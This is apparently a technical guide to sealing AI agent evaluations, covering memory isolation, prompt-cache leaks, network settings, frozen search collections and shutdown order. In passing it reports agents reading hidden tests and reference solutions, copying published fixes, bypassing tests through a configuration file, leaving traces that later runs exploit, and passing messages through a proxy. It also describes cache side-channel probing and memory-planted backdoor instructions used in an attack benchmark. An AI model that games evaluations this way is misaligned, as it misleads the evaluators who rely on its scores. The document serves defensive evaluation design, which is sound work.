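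| Arrangement | Contents | Names | Sizes | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only base with a private layer for each run | Private | Private | The amount of free space on the host's disk | Files load faster if another run has just read them |
| Separate namespaces in one service | Private if the service checks every request | "Name already taken" errors, or public lists of users | Shared storage limits, or gaps in order numbers | Slower when other runs are busy |
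| Content-addressed store that every run can read | Open to any run that has the digest | Digests, if the store lists them | File sizes, which Bazel includes in its digests | A quick reply shows that the file was already there |

For example, runs in a shared test shop may have separate accounts but draw on one series of order numbers. If an agent's first order is number 1042 and its next is 1047, it can work out that other accounts placed four orders in between. This probably wouldn't help it with a shopping task. But if runs can also create names or use up storage, agents could use those changes to signal each other without access to each other's files.

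How strictly runs need to be separated depends on what the evaluation measures. For ordinary coding tasks, runs can usually share a service if each run's contents are private and its resource limits are fixed. If evaluators want to know whether agents would try to coordinate, or if the agents have a reason to, each run should have its own copy of the service. Giving each namespace a long random name also helps, because other runs can't guess it, but it doesn't replace access checks.

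### Agents with memory

Some evaluations test whether an agent learns from earlier work, so deleting its notes after each session would remove what they measure. In that case, the unit to seal is the whole sequence of sessions. Each sequence gets its own memory store. Sessions within a sequence have to run in order, but different sequences can run at the same time.

*DreamBench-SWE* uses sequences of three coding sessions. The first two introduce a fact about the project, such as a reviewer's rule that exports must contain a particular marker. The third requires the marker but doesn't mention it. Because the marker is arbitrary, the agent has to remember it rather than work it out. The main experiment ran each of 60 sequences with three random seeds, which gave 180 final sessions for each memory system. *DreamBench-SWE* bases its main statistical test on the 60 sequences and treats the seeds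 as repeated observations, because attempts at the same sequence aren't independent tests of memory.

The third session starts with the earlier sessions' code as well as their notes, even if that code failed its tests. A comparison group without a memory store shows how much agents can do with the code alone. These agents passed 21 of 180 final sessions, compared with 89 for agents with a word-for-word record of earlier events. Of the 21 passes, 18 came from two groups of tasks that agents without memory always passed, so those tasks weren't testing memory. They passed only 3 of the other 162 sessions. A much higher number would have suggested that the facts were reaching them by another route.

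*DreamBench-SWE* used namespaces to separate notes in Mem0, a hosted memory service. Each sequence had its own user ID for each run, condition and seed, and the harness searched only the notes under that ID. But separate memory stores don't protect the rest of the sandbox. *DreamBench-SWE* had to repeat its evaluation after an audit found that agents could access the hidden tests and reference solutions.

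Evaluators also have to decide what should carry over from one session to the next. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PASB, a benchmark of persistent sycophancy. An agent shows this if it accepts a user's doubtful claim, writes it down and relies on the note in a later conversation. Each of the 1,600 tasks has a five-turn chat in which the user makes the claim, then a second chat with three neutral questions.

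The harness starts each task's sandbox from a frozen copy and discards the sandbox at the end. Between the two chats, it deletes the conversation, temporary tool outputs and the runtime cache, but keeps the workspace. The agent can therefore carry the claim forward only in notes it chose to write. If the harness left the old conversation in a cache, the evaluators couldn't tell whether a later answer came from the notes.

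Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, follow-up answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs in which it had not. The agents chose what to save and may have saved the claims they found most convincing, which could explain part of the gap. An experiment with one model gives better evidence that the notes matter. When Mao and colleagues strongly instructed the model not to save such claims, its failure rate fell to the level of runs in which the agent had saved nothing.

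A memory store can start with entries in it. Some of the agents that Ren and colleagues tested received eight general rules from earlier repairs, such as diagnosing a fault before acting. The researchers wrote the list in advance and checked that it contained no details of the case being tested. The list is a declared input, and evaluators can add its digest to the start manifest. But the simpler agent in the comparison didn't get the rules, so the researchers don't attribute the difference between the two systems to any one feature.

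### Prompt caches on model servers

Runs in separate sandboxes may still share a model server's prompt cache, which stores calculations so the server can reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. In an example usage report from UK AISI, 11,442 of the 13,684 tokens came from the cache. Anthropic charges about 90% less for cached tokens.

The server software vLLM follows the build rule. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) explains that vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and names each block by a hash of its tokens and the previous block's name. The name therefore covers all the text up to that point, so a run gets stored calculations only for text in its own prompt. With a prompt cache, unlike a response cache, the model still generates a new response instead of reusing another run's answer.

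But it can change the response time, and sometimes the numbers. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) includes a table of 13 responses from a service that turns text into a list of numbers. Two took 36 and 38 milliseconds, and the others took between 78 and 118. The two fast responses had identical numbers, which differed slightly from those in all the slower ones. A difference this small could occasionally change a model's next word, as could the other rounding effects on shared servers.

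Someone can also use the cache deliberately to find out what other people have sent. Sun and Xiao sent a candidate text to a vLLM server along with several short requests and measured when the short requests finished. If the text was already in the cache, the server skipped some work, so the requests queued behind it finished sooner. For texts of at least 256 tokens, on a server running at up to half its capacity, a single test's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by at least 98 percentage points.

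This reveals whether somebody sent a text that the tester already has. Recovering unknown text is much harder, but Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) did it once under controlled conditions in *KeyPooling*. Many services report how many tokens came from the cache, so a tester who knows the beginning of a prompt can try possible continuations and see which one raises the count. On one commercial route, the researchers recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted. The method needs precise counts, stable routing and many requests, so prompt caches mostly leak timing and whether a known text was sent.

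An agent in a sealed sandbox can't normally do any of this, because the harness sends the requests and doesn't show the agent the timing or token counts. The risk is greater if the task lets the agent call a model itself. Evaluators should then give the agent credentials from a different account than the harness uses, preferably one in a different organization. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI separates caches by organization and Anthropic by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces in an organization. That limit is too low to give each run in a batch of 5,000 its own workspace.

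Gateways that forward requests to several providers may remove even this separation. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) investigated whether shared credentials at the gateway OpenRouter could undo the providers' isolation. Sun and colleagues later tested 28 of OpenRouter's model listings and found that one account could read cache entries created by another on 12 of them. An evaluation that uses a gateway may therefore share a cache with unrelated users.

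Evaluators who run their own vLLM server can add a different secret value, called a salt, to each run's requests. The salt becomes part of the first block's name, so each run can reuse its own calculations but not another run's. The drawback is that every run has to process the system prompt and tool descriptions again. Evaluators who use a hosted model may not be able to turn prompt caching off. According to UK AISI, Anthropic is the only provider that allows it.

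For most evaluations, leaving the cache on and recording the cached-token counts is reasonable, because the time saved per request is small. In one of Sun and Xiao's tests, reusing 1,024 tokens made later requests finish about 68 milliseconds sooner, which would add up to about a minute over a thousand requests. If an evaluation limits elapsed time, runs that start with a full cache can do slightly more before the limit. Limiting tokens or steps instead avoids this advantage.

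Graphics-card memory needs more caution when the agent uses the card directly, for example to train a model. Data from one program may stay in the card's memory until something clears or overwrites it. Whether another program can read that data depends on the card and its driver, so evaluators should treat the memory as a possible way for content to pass between runs. The simplest protection is to give each run a whole card, then stop every process that used it and reset it before the next run.

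## Choosing what the run may reach on the network

Private folders and separate caches keep runs apart on the evaluators' own machines. If the sandbox has a network connection, runs can still affect each other through the systems they connect to, and an agent may also find answers there that didn't come from another run. Evaluators can't inspect or hash the whole internet, so they have to choose how much of it a run can reach. The table lists five settings, from the most closed to the most open.

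| Setting | What it guarantees | Tasks it rules out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing enters or leaves through the sandbox's connections | Any task that needs a website, a download or a remote service | Tests that contact a website fail whatever the agent does, and search tools outside the sandbox stay open |
| Local copies of services, one set per run | Every run starts with the same sites, and its changes go no further | Tasks that need current information or a site nobody has copied | The copies lack features of the real sites, or runs share one copy to save space |
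| Proxy for listed, pinned packages | Runs can install the listed files and reach nothing else | Web research, and solutions that need an unlisted package | The list is too broad and lets in a release that contains the answer |
| Recorded responses or a frozen collection of pages | The same request gets the same response, if the search ranking is frozen too | Tasks that need current information or real transactions | The agent requests something nobody saved |
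| Live web | Nothing about what a run will find | Tasks whose answers are already online | Pages change, answers turn up, and runs leave traces for each other |

Evaluators should record the network setting they choose in the start manifest, along with the digest of any package list, recording or page collection that the setting uses.

### No network

An agent built on a hosted model can work in a sandbox with no network connections, because the harness can contact the model from outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect works this way, staying outside the sandbox and sending in the commands that the model requests.

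Some agent programs have a built-in web search that doesn't go through the sandbox, so it may keep working after the sandbox's network is turned off. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked agents to forecast events from the second half of 2026 using only information published before July. They replaced the built-in search in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code with their own tools, designed to return only material from before that cutoff.

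Running without a network suits tasks like the login repair, where the image can hold everything the agent needs. AISI notes that for more open-ended tasks, it is hard to predict which tools an agent will use. Evaluators can do a few trial runs with an open connection, log what the agents download, and add the useful packages to the image before the real runs.

### Local copies of services

Some tasks need a website that the agent can change, such as the shop in WebArena, which evaluators host themselves. Giving each run its own copy of the site stops orders and settings from carrying over to the next run, and deleting the copy removes all the agent's changes.

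The main drawback of giving each run its own copy of a site is the disk space required. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports that WebArena's copy of Wikipedia alone takes 89 GB, so fifty full copies would take about 4.5 TB. Copy-on-write avoids most of this, and runs can share a single copy of a site that agents can only read. *BrowserAgent* (2025) used one offline copy of Wikipedia, with content from 2022, and gave each run its own browser session. It ran 64 browsers at once on a machine with 32 processors. A shop, by contrast, needs a separate database for each run.

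In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write about 2,800 small websites for training web agents at Apple. The sites save data such as the contents of a shopping cart in the visitor's browser instead of a database, so each new browser session starts with a new copy of the site. Each action takes 50 to 150 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds before. But the sites have no real accounts, payments or other users, so they can't test an agent on tasks that depend on those.

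### A proxy for packages

Many coding tasks require the agent to install software. A package proxy sits between the sandbox and the public registries, forwarding permitted requests and refusing the rest. In the stricter harness that Jain describes, Cursor blocks all network access by default but lets the agent install dependencies through a proxy that allows only listed package registries. Jain calls this a "best-effort control".

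Caution is needed partly because a registry holds every release of a library, including later ones. If the task is to fix an old bug in Django and the proxy allows the whole Python registry, the agent can download a newer Django and copy the fix from it. An allow-list of exact files, with hashes taken from the project's lockfile, prevents this. Some projects install packages directly from GitHub, which also hosts the published fixes. Downloading those packages beforehand and serving them from the proxy is safer than adding GitHub to the allow-list.

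The stricter list may block a good solution that uses a library nobody thought to include. Evaluators can't tell from the score whether an agent failed because it lacked the ability or because it couldn't get a package, so the proxy should log every request it refuses. The proxy should also be unable to store anything that agents send, or runs could exchange messages through it, as they did in the case METR investigated.

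### Why replay works for builds and only partly for agents

A build requests the same files each time, so an engineer can save them once and serve them from disk for as long as anyone needs the build.

An agent's requests vary from run to run. Two agents may type different words into the same search box, and a recording of the first agent's visit has no response to the second agent's query. Even rare gaps matter in a long run. If a recording covers each request with probability $c$, and the requests are independent, then a run that makes $n$ requests stays inside the recording with probability

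$$P = c^n.$$

If a recording covers 99% of requests, a run that makes 100 independent requests has about a 37% chance of finding them all in the recording. Real requests aren't independent, since an agent that leaves the recorded path will probably stay off it, but the calculation shows why a recording that seems nearly complete can still fail most runs.

Besides their artificial sites, Kar and colleagues made recordings of real ones, in four steps:

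1. An agent browses a site while software saves every request and response.
2. The software plays the visit back. Some requests find no match even though they mean the same thing, because the page adds the current time or a session token to them.
3. The software compares each unmatched request with similar recorded ones, finds the parts that changed, and writes rules for that site to ignore them. It also invents responses for requests the page doesn't need, such as visitor statistics.
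4. An agent attempts the task with the network completely off. The researchers keep the session only if the agent succeeds.

This produced 15,600 recorded environments with tasks. The rules in step 3 handle requests that differ only in form, but they can't supply a page that nobody visited. If there is no exact match, the system tries looser ones, and one that is too loose could give the agent the wrong page.

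Step 4 makes sense for training, which was the purpose, but it would bias an evaluation because the remaining tasks are those that one agent could finish inside the recording. Another agent might take a better route, reach a page that the first never opened, and fail.

Recordings also work poorly when the agent changes something on the site. If the agent adds shoes to its cart, the real site would show them there, but the recording can only return the cart as it was during the recorded visit. Kar and colleagues say such tasks are difficult to capture, which is one reason they also built artificial sites.

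When a run requests a page that is missing from the recording, it is better to return a clear error, log it, and report how many requests went unanswered in each run. Fetching the page from the live web and adding it to the recording would turn the recording into a writable cache, and whichever run requested a page first would determine what later runs received.

### BrowseComp-Plus: a frozen collection

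If the task is to find information, evaluators can save the text of many pages and give the agent a tool for searching them, so they don't need to imitate whole websites.

*BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, did this for BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. A typical question asks for the title of a publication and gives only indirect clues, such as where one of its authors taught. The researchers first needed pages that supported each answer, so they gave OpenAI's o3 model the question and the answer and had it search for evidence for every clue. It failed on 124 questions, and the researchers dropped another 137 because they couldn't download at least one of the pages. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the rest and looking for missing evidence, after which 830 questions remained.

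A collection with only the right pages would be too easy to search. The researchers therefore broke each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for these, and added the results as distractions. The collection has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has about 6 documents with evidence and 76 without.

In a test of whether the evidence was sufficient, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given all the supporting documents for each one. Human annotators confirmed that the documents also contained the answers to the remaining questions. With an ordinary keyword search over the whole collection, the same model answered only 14.6% correctly.

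The search program affects the score so much that evaluators have to pin it too. With the same documents, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions using keyword search and 70.1% using a program that compares meanings. With live Google search, it answered 59.9%. A benchmark on the live web can therefore become easier or harder when the search company changes its ranking, even if no page has changed.

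Some frozen web collections don't fix search rankings. In *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), agents spend 4 to 18 hours on engineering problems. They can search and read a snapshot of the web from 1 October 2026, but they can't download packages, code, data or models, and they have no other network access. Cole and colleagues point out that the snapshot keeps what agents can read the same across evaluation dates but doesn't control search rankings.

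Wang and colleagues describe similar problems in RetroSearch, a tool from an earlier forecasting benchmark. It searches Google live and then removes pages that aren't in its collection. The same query can give different results in two runs. Google may also rank a page highly because of later events, which hints at the outcome the agent has to forecast. Wang and colleagues' own archive of about 20 million news pages avoids both problems because it ranks pages using only the archived text.

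Freezing a collection also reduces coverage. *BrowseComp-Plus* leaves out about a third of the original questions, and those that remain may favour pages that o3 finds easily. It consists of text, so it doesn't test whether an agent can use an interactive page. A frozen collection also doesn't stop a model from using what it learned in training, and GPT-5 answered 26% of the questions without searching. Still, every run gets the same documents, and searching them leaves no trace. Researchers continue to use the collection alongside live tests. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), for instance, ran agents on it and on three live-web benchmarks.

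### The live web

Evaluators who use the live web can't keep what the agent finds the same across runs, but they can record it so that others can check a run, even though they can't repeat it. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark of long searches that start from images, notes that results vary with the time, the place and the search provider. It records the provider, the query, the time, and the rank, address, title and excerpt of each result, because the provider doesn't reveal which version of the ranking it is using. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) saves the pages that agents cite before it grades their answers, so a correct answer isn't marked wrong because a price changed overnight.

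The questions and answers may also be online. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset, with answers, on the hosting site Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

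Blocking one site isn't enough. When Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages from before the benchmark's release, scores fell on the whole set. This suggests later pages on other sites had helped too. But some of those pages may have contained useful information rather than answers, and the date filter misses pages that lack a date, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop contamination caused.

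Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a fuller procedure for the same exam. Anthropic blocked a list of sites in both the search tool and the page reader, had another model review every transcript, and checked the flagged transcripts by hand. It marked an answer wrong if the agent had found it in a source about the exam. An improved check later caught three cases the original had missed.

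The improved check also found 11 more unintended solutions in a BrowseComp test that used several agents at once. Anthropic blocked the sources and repeated those questions, and the agents still answered 8 of the 11 correctly. Without the repeat, Anthropic would not have known that the leaked material mattered less than the number of cases suggests.

Date filters can also let later information through. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found the Brave search engine's date filter quite reliable but still had to check the content of the pages, because a page with an old address may show new text or list today's headlines beside an old article. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model review each live page without seeing the question or the answer. It withheld 16% of 302,561 pages because they contained later information or their date was unclear.

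### What Cursor's comparison measures

Jain's report directly estimates how much open access can add to a coding score. Cursor ran the same models in its standard harness and in the stricter one, which hides the project's later history and allows only package downloads. Cursor sells Composer 2.5, one of the models in the comparison.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard | SWE-bench Pro, strict | SWE-bench Multilingual, standard | SWE-bench Multilingual, strict |
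|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Changed by under 1 point | Changed by under 1 point | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, even though Cursor ran the test and had a reason to make its own model look good. Jain says Cursor doesn't consider the model's standard score reliable. But Cursor also has an interest in public benchmarks looking worse, because it promotes its own benchmark, built from private code.

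Most of the drop probably came from closing off the web, but Cursor closed off the git history at the same time and didn't measure the two effects separately. Its AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had found the published fix online in 57% of its runs on SWE-bench Pro and in the git history in 9%. In one run, the agent requested the list of changed files from GitHub. In another, an agent found a copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the reference solution.

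The models could have solved many of these tasks without looking up the answer. According to the auditor, 63% of Opus 4.8's successes used a retrieved fix, which is about 55% of all tasks. Yet the score fell by only 14 points. If the other tasks were unaffected, the model still solved roughly three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up.

The comparison between models changes more. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness and by 6.0 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. The strict harness also blocks documentation and other legitimate help, which could account for part of the drop. But Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing, so at least that model didn't depend on such help.

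The published fixes are undeclared inputs that every run in the standard harness could reach. The comparison estimates how much access to them affects results, but none of this measures leakage between runs.

### Traces that later runs found

Anthropic found that information had leaked between runs of BrowseComp. Some shopping sites automatically create a permanent page for each search, with the search words in its address. Agents working on the benchmark had entered parts of the questions into these sites, and later agents came across the resulting pages. One of them correctly concluded that several AI agents had already run searches for the same puzzle.

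A later agent could learn from the pages that the question was probably a test, and perhaps how earlier agents had broken it into parts, but the pages held no answers. These hints are weak, so I expect them to affect scores much less than a published solution would. But they accumulate with every evaluation, so a model tested in June may find more of them than one tested in January.

This leak is hard to block because the agents only searched. A proxy that refuses uploads and posts would have let the searches through, since a search looks like reading even if the site saves the search terms. Blocking individual addresses isn't enough either, because other sites may create pages in the same way. Giving the agents a frozen collection to search prevents the leak, because their searches never reach a public site.

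AISI routinely allowed internet access in its cyber tests until the July 2026 cyber evaluation, in which agents in later runs used material that an earlier agent had left on a public website. Evaluators must now justify such access each time. AISI is adding finer network controls, which its other evaluations already had, to the simulated networks it uses for cyber tests. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run.

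### The objection that sealed tests are unrealistic

Agents in ordinary use have internet access, so a test without it may be a poor guide to how they will perform. *WebCoach* (2025) tests agents on live websites for this reason. Real sites have login pages and changing content and layouts, so an agent that does well on a saved copy may fail on them. AISI had a similar reason for its earlier policy, since a capable human attacker would also have internet access.

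How much realism a sealed test loses depends on the task. Wang and colleagues measured this by giving eight models the same 287 forecasting questions with no search, with the offline archive, with screened live search, and with both. They scored the forecasts on a scale where always answering 50% gets 50 points and a perfect forecaster gets 100. The archive alone improved scores about four fifths as much as both sources together, and the difference between one source and both was not statistically significant for any model.

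But the results differed considerably between subjects. For questions about technology, health and culture, the archive added about 1.7 to 3.5 points, and adding live search raised the gain to between 4.0 and 6.3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the deciding information was often on company and regulator websites, which a news archive may not include. A frozen news archive may therefore be realistic enough for a question about a central bank but inadequate for one about a drug approval.

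Evaluators can also make a sealed test more realistic by varying it on purpose. Ishmam and Marino built six versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with a design from a different period of the web, and set the same 231 goals on every version. Because the tasks and data stay the same, a change in the score must come from the design or from chance. On the live web, an agent's score might fall because a site moved its search box, a page disappeared, or the search engine changed its ranking, and the evaluators would have trouble telling which.

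The better reply to the objection is that network access has to match the claim. If evaluators want to say that a model can fix bugs, the agent shouldn't be able to download the fix, even though a working programmer would. Jain accepts that some evaluations should leave the network open because they test how well an agent uses everything around a project. If evaluators want to say that an agent can book a flight on today's websites, they can't show it with a saved copy. They have to use the live web, give the dates of the runs, and look for traces left by earlier runs.

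Evaluators often open the network for a specific purpose but allow more access than that purpose requires. AISI says it gave agents internet access partly so they could download the tools they needed. A proxy with a pinned set of security tools might have met that need without letting the agents post on public sites.

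## Ending a run and resetting what it touched

Network settings limit which outside systems a run can change, but some changes happen after the agent has stopped. In the login task, the agent might start a program that reruns the tests whenever a file changes, then report that it has finished. The program would keep running and could rewrite a file while the evaluators score the repair, or occupy a network port that the next run needs. Outside the sandbox, a test shop may still have a refund waiting in a queue.

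Casheekar and Tangirala use "endpoint" for the moment when the evaluator stops requesting actions. Evaluators usually score the state at that point and count the run as one trial. But the score is final only if nothing can still change it, and the run is a separate trial only if it can't affect another run.

### Finality and separation

Casheekar and Tangirala define a condition for each of these claims. Outcome finality holds when the evidence fixes the reported result, so that no later event can change it. Cross-unit separation holds when no unit can change another's relevant starting conditions or outcome. A unit is whatever the analysis counts as one observation, which is usually a run but may be a whole sequence of sessions for agents with memory.

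Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose the task is to refund an order in a test shop, and the shop processes refunds a minute after the request. If the evaluators wait a minute and confirm the refund, the result is final. But if the next run uses the same account, it starts with an order already refunded, so the runs aren't separate. If the evaluators instead give each run its own copy of the shop and score it immediately, the runs are separate, but they may record a failure for a refund that goes through a minute later.

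Whether a result is final also depends on what the score measures. "The agent requested the refund", "the refund went through within 24 hours" and "the refund eventually went through" are different outcomes, and only the first is settled when the run ends. Similarly, an agent that hasn't finished after 30 actions has failed if the task was to finish within 30, but its unfinished work may still succeed if that is just when the evaluators stop watching.

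Some evaluations meet both conditions by design. In tau-bench's retail tasks, ordinary Python functions finish changing the shop's data before they return, and each attempt gets a new copy of the data.

### The replay experiment

Casheekar and Tangirala's demonstration with late writes was half of an experiment that also tested how the timing of scoring changes the result. In both halves, a program replayed fixed tool calls, without a model, against a small service that acknowledged each write request and applied it after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Running five schedules ten times at each delay gave 200 trials per condition.

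To test finality, the researchers scored the write in three ways.

| Scoring policy | Successes with no delay | Successes with a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the endpoint | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 |
| Wait for the write to finish, then score | 50 of 50 | 150 of 150 |
| Cancel the write, confirm the cancellation, then score | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 |

The success rate was therefore 25% or 100% for identical behavior. Scoring at the endpoint gave the wrong final label in all 150 delayed trials, because all of those writes would have succeeded. Cancelling gives the same numbers, but its failures are final, since the service has confirmed that the write can't happen. Because the evaluators caused those failures, cancelling is fair only if the task required the write to finish before the endpoint. In a control where writes finished before returning, the policies' labels matched the final result in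 all 600 trials.

To test whether runs stayed separate, the researchers replayed runs A and B as a pair under five conditions. Run B first set the service to B's own starting value, and B succeeded if the service still had that value at scoring.

| Condition | Pairs in which A changed B |
|---|---|
| Both runs share the service's state | 150 of 200 |
| Each run has its own keys in the service | 0 of 200 |
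| Verified reset before B starts | 0 of 200 |
| A requests no write | 0 of 200 |
| B runs before A | 0 of 200 |

When there was no delay, A's write had already finished, so B's starting value replaced it. In the 150 pairs with a delay, A's write arrived after B had set its starting value and overwrote it. The verified reset worked because it waited for A's write to finish before restoring the value and checking it. A late write can also undo the reset when evaluators restore a shared database as soon as an agent stops.

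The figure of 150 out of 200 reflects the researchers' choice of four delays, three of them longer than zero, so it isn't a rate for real benchmarks.

### What ten evaluations document

The same researchers' review of ten evaluations also checked whether the public documents explain what happens to unfinished work.

| What the documents cover | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
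|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the environment resets, or what it keeps on purpose | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| What happens to unfinished work | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence for scoring runs separately | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

None of the ten gives a complete rule for unfinished work. The question doesn't apply to tau-bench or ToolSandbox, two benchmarks whose tools are Python functions. RE-Bench, which tests agents on AI research tasks, lets them start long computations and background processes, but its documents don't explain what happens to processes still running when the time runs out. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, resets its virtual machine to a snapshot before each task, but its documents don't cover services outside the machine, so they are only partial evidence that runs are kept separate.

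*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents resist attacks, and 104 of its 496 tasks start with memory that contains harmful instructions. Some of these instructions tell the agent to schedule a job that opens a backdoor. If a reset missed the memory or the job scheduler, one task's attack could reach the next task. AgentCanary uses a temporary container for each task, and it is one of the three evaluations with explicit evidence for separate scoring. It also records the processes that agents start, but has no stated rule for settling pending actions before scoring.

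The review covers only what was public on 15 August 2026, and one reviewer did all the coding.

### Shutting down in order

A shutdown procedure that covers both conditions has seven steps:

1. Stop the agent.
2. Settle or cancel every open operation.
3. Export the results.
4. Halt the sandbox.
5. Start a separate environment and score the results there.
6. Destroy both environments and anything the run created elsewhere.
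7. Revoke the run's credentials.

**Stopping the agent.** Closing the agent's connection to the model doesn't end the programs the agent started. *CORAL* (2026), a system in which several agents work on open-ended problems, records the process numbers of its agents and their manager so that one command can end them all. That command first sends a signal that lets them save their sessions, then forces them to quit. The commands an agent runs can also start further processes. When one of these commands times out, *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the service Amazon uses to run sandboxes for training agents, kills the command's whole process group.

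**Settling open operations.** Evaluators should decide before the run how long to wait for open operations and what to do if they haven't finished by then. A cancellation counts only when the service confirms that the operation can no longer take effect. If the service never answers, the result is unresolved, unless every possible outcome would give the same score. For instance, a receipt still waiting to be emailed doesn't matter if the score depends only on the refund. Repeating a request can make things worse, because a command that timed out may already have done part of its work. Sandman therefore sends each command only once.

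**Exporting the results.** *AgentS4D* exports the agent's files, the record of its actions, summaries of the final state and receipts from the services it used. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, also saves the services' logs of the requests they received, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. The agent may have altered the tools used for the export, so *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, ignores the repository's git configuration when it captures the agent's changes. A hook or an ignore rule could otherwise hide an edit.

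Any result that exists only in memory, such as the state of a running server, has to be exported before the run is halted. If the results are files, halting first is safer, because no process can change them during the copy. *VerusWeave* (2026), which tests whether agents can repair mathematical proofs about programs, stops the container after 20 minutes and then looks for the output file.

Scoring should happen in a separate environment that receives as little as possible from the agent's sandbox. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) uses a minimal container with no network and only the copied results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark of long chains of coding requests, copies only the repository's git data into a new container with the same image digest, then restores the grader's files and runs hidden tests. Yan and colleagues' training program transfers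 the agent's changes as a patch and leaves out test-configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.

Tests run the agent's code, so scoring can start new background processes. *sudo L7* stops leftover processes before grading, after the automatic checks, and when the grader finishes.

Some results can't be moved out of the agent's environment and have to be scored there. *MacAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on Mac desktops, and its scoring programs inspect the machine's final state. *Claw-Eval* also scores inside the agent's container, but adds the grading scripts and reference answers only after the agent has terminated. The agent can't read them, but a process it left running might. Evaluators who score in place should therefore end every process that the result doesn't need before they add the answers.

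The scoring environment needs its own start manifest. Yan and colleagues scored the reference solutions to the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under different conditions, and the verdicts on 15 of them changed, 11 when outgoing network traffic was blocked. Access to the scoring environment also matters, because a command run there during scoring could change the result. In an earlier version of Sandman, an unrelated container on the same cluster could run commands in other sandboxes. Each sandbox now requires its own token for every call except health checks.

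A harness can request a deletion and still leave a sandbox running. It may also stop waiting for a new sandbox that later starts anyway, leaving nothing responsible for removing it. In one of Yan and colleagues' stress tests, 5,904 sandboxes remained until the final cleanup, and at the peak there were at least 4,181 more sandboxes than places for agents. Sandman now finishes creating every sandbox it starts, even if the caller has left, and repeats each deletion until the cluster confirms it.

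The researchers then started 300 sandboxes and cancelled requests at random times. Sandman left nothing behind, while OpenSandbox, an open-source alternative, left sandboxes running for 191 of 215 cancelled requests. The comparison favours Sandman somewhat, because its developers ran the test and set OpenSandbox's sandboxes to last four hours instead of the default ten minutes. Even with the default, a leftover sandbox could still be running when the next run starts.

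Evaluators sometimes keep a sandbox to investigate a fault. *AgentS4D* records each container it keeps and excludes it from later runs.

**Revoking credentials.** Revoking credentials comes last because the harness may need them to check pending operations and delete accounts. It is still necessary after the sandbox is gone, since a password that the agent copied to a website continues to work. If each run has its own credentials, revoking them won't disturb other runs. If the agent may be causing harm, the evaluators should instead revoke access at once and, if necessary, report the result as unresolved. Casheekar and Tangirala note that waiting for a result can allow harm to continue, so safety needs separate controls.

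### The handover in AppSci-Bench

*AppSci-Bench* shows how the order can protect a score. A model has a few hours to build an agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices. This phase uses four kinds of container: one holds the business's data and tools, one is the model's workspace, one simulates a customer the model can interview, and one runs the agent the model has built.

For scoring, the benchmark needs a data container with new cases. It gives this container the same name and network address as the old one so the finished agent can find it without changes. But a background process still running from the building phase could use the same address to read the evaluation data.

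The harness therefore does the following:

1. It takes a snapshot of the model's filesystem.
2. It halts the model's container, which ends any background process there.
3. It stops the simulated customer.
4. It removes the old data container.
5. It starts the container with the evaluation data and redeploys the finished agent.

If the harness started the evaluation container before halting the workspace, both would briefly exist at once, and a program that checked the address every second could find the new data. Using a fresh container wouldn't prevent this, because the leftover process would be in a different one. When the harness scores several cases at once, it gives each group its own copy of the evaluation environment, which also keeps the scoring runs separate.

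The order matters less for some of the seven tasks. Three attach their inputs to each case and put none in the data container. The customer-records task uses the same data in both phases and withholds only the questions.

### Destroying a sandbox or cleaning it

Once the evaluators have the score, they can destroy the sandbox or clean it for another run. *MacAgentBench* destroys it. Each task runs in a virtual machine that writes to a copy-on-write layer over a shared image, and deleting the layer removes every change to the disk, including changes nobody knew about. A new machine is ready within 30 seconds.

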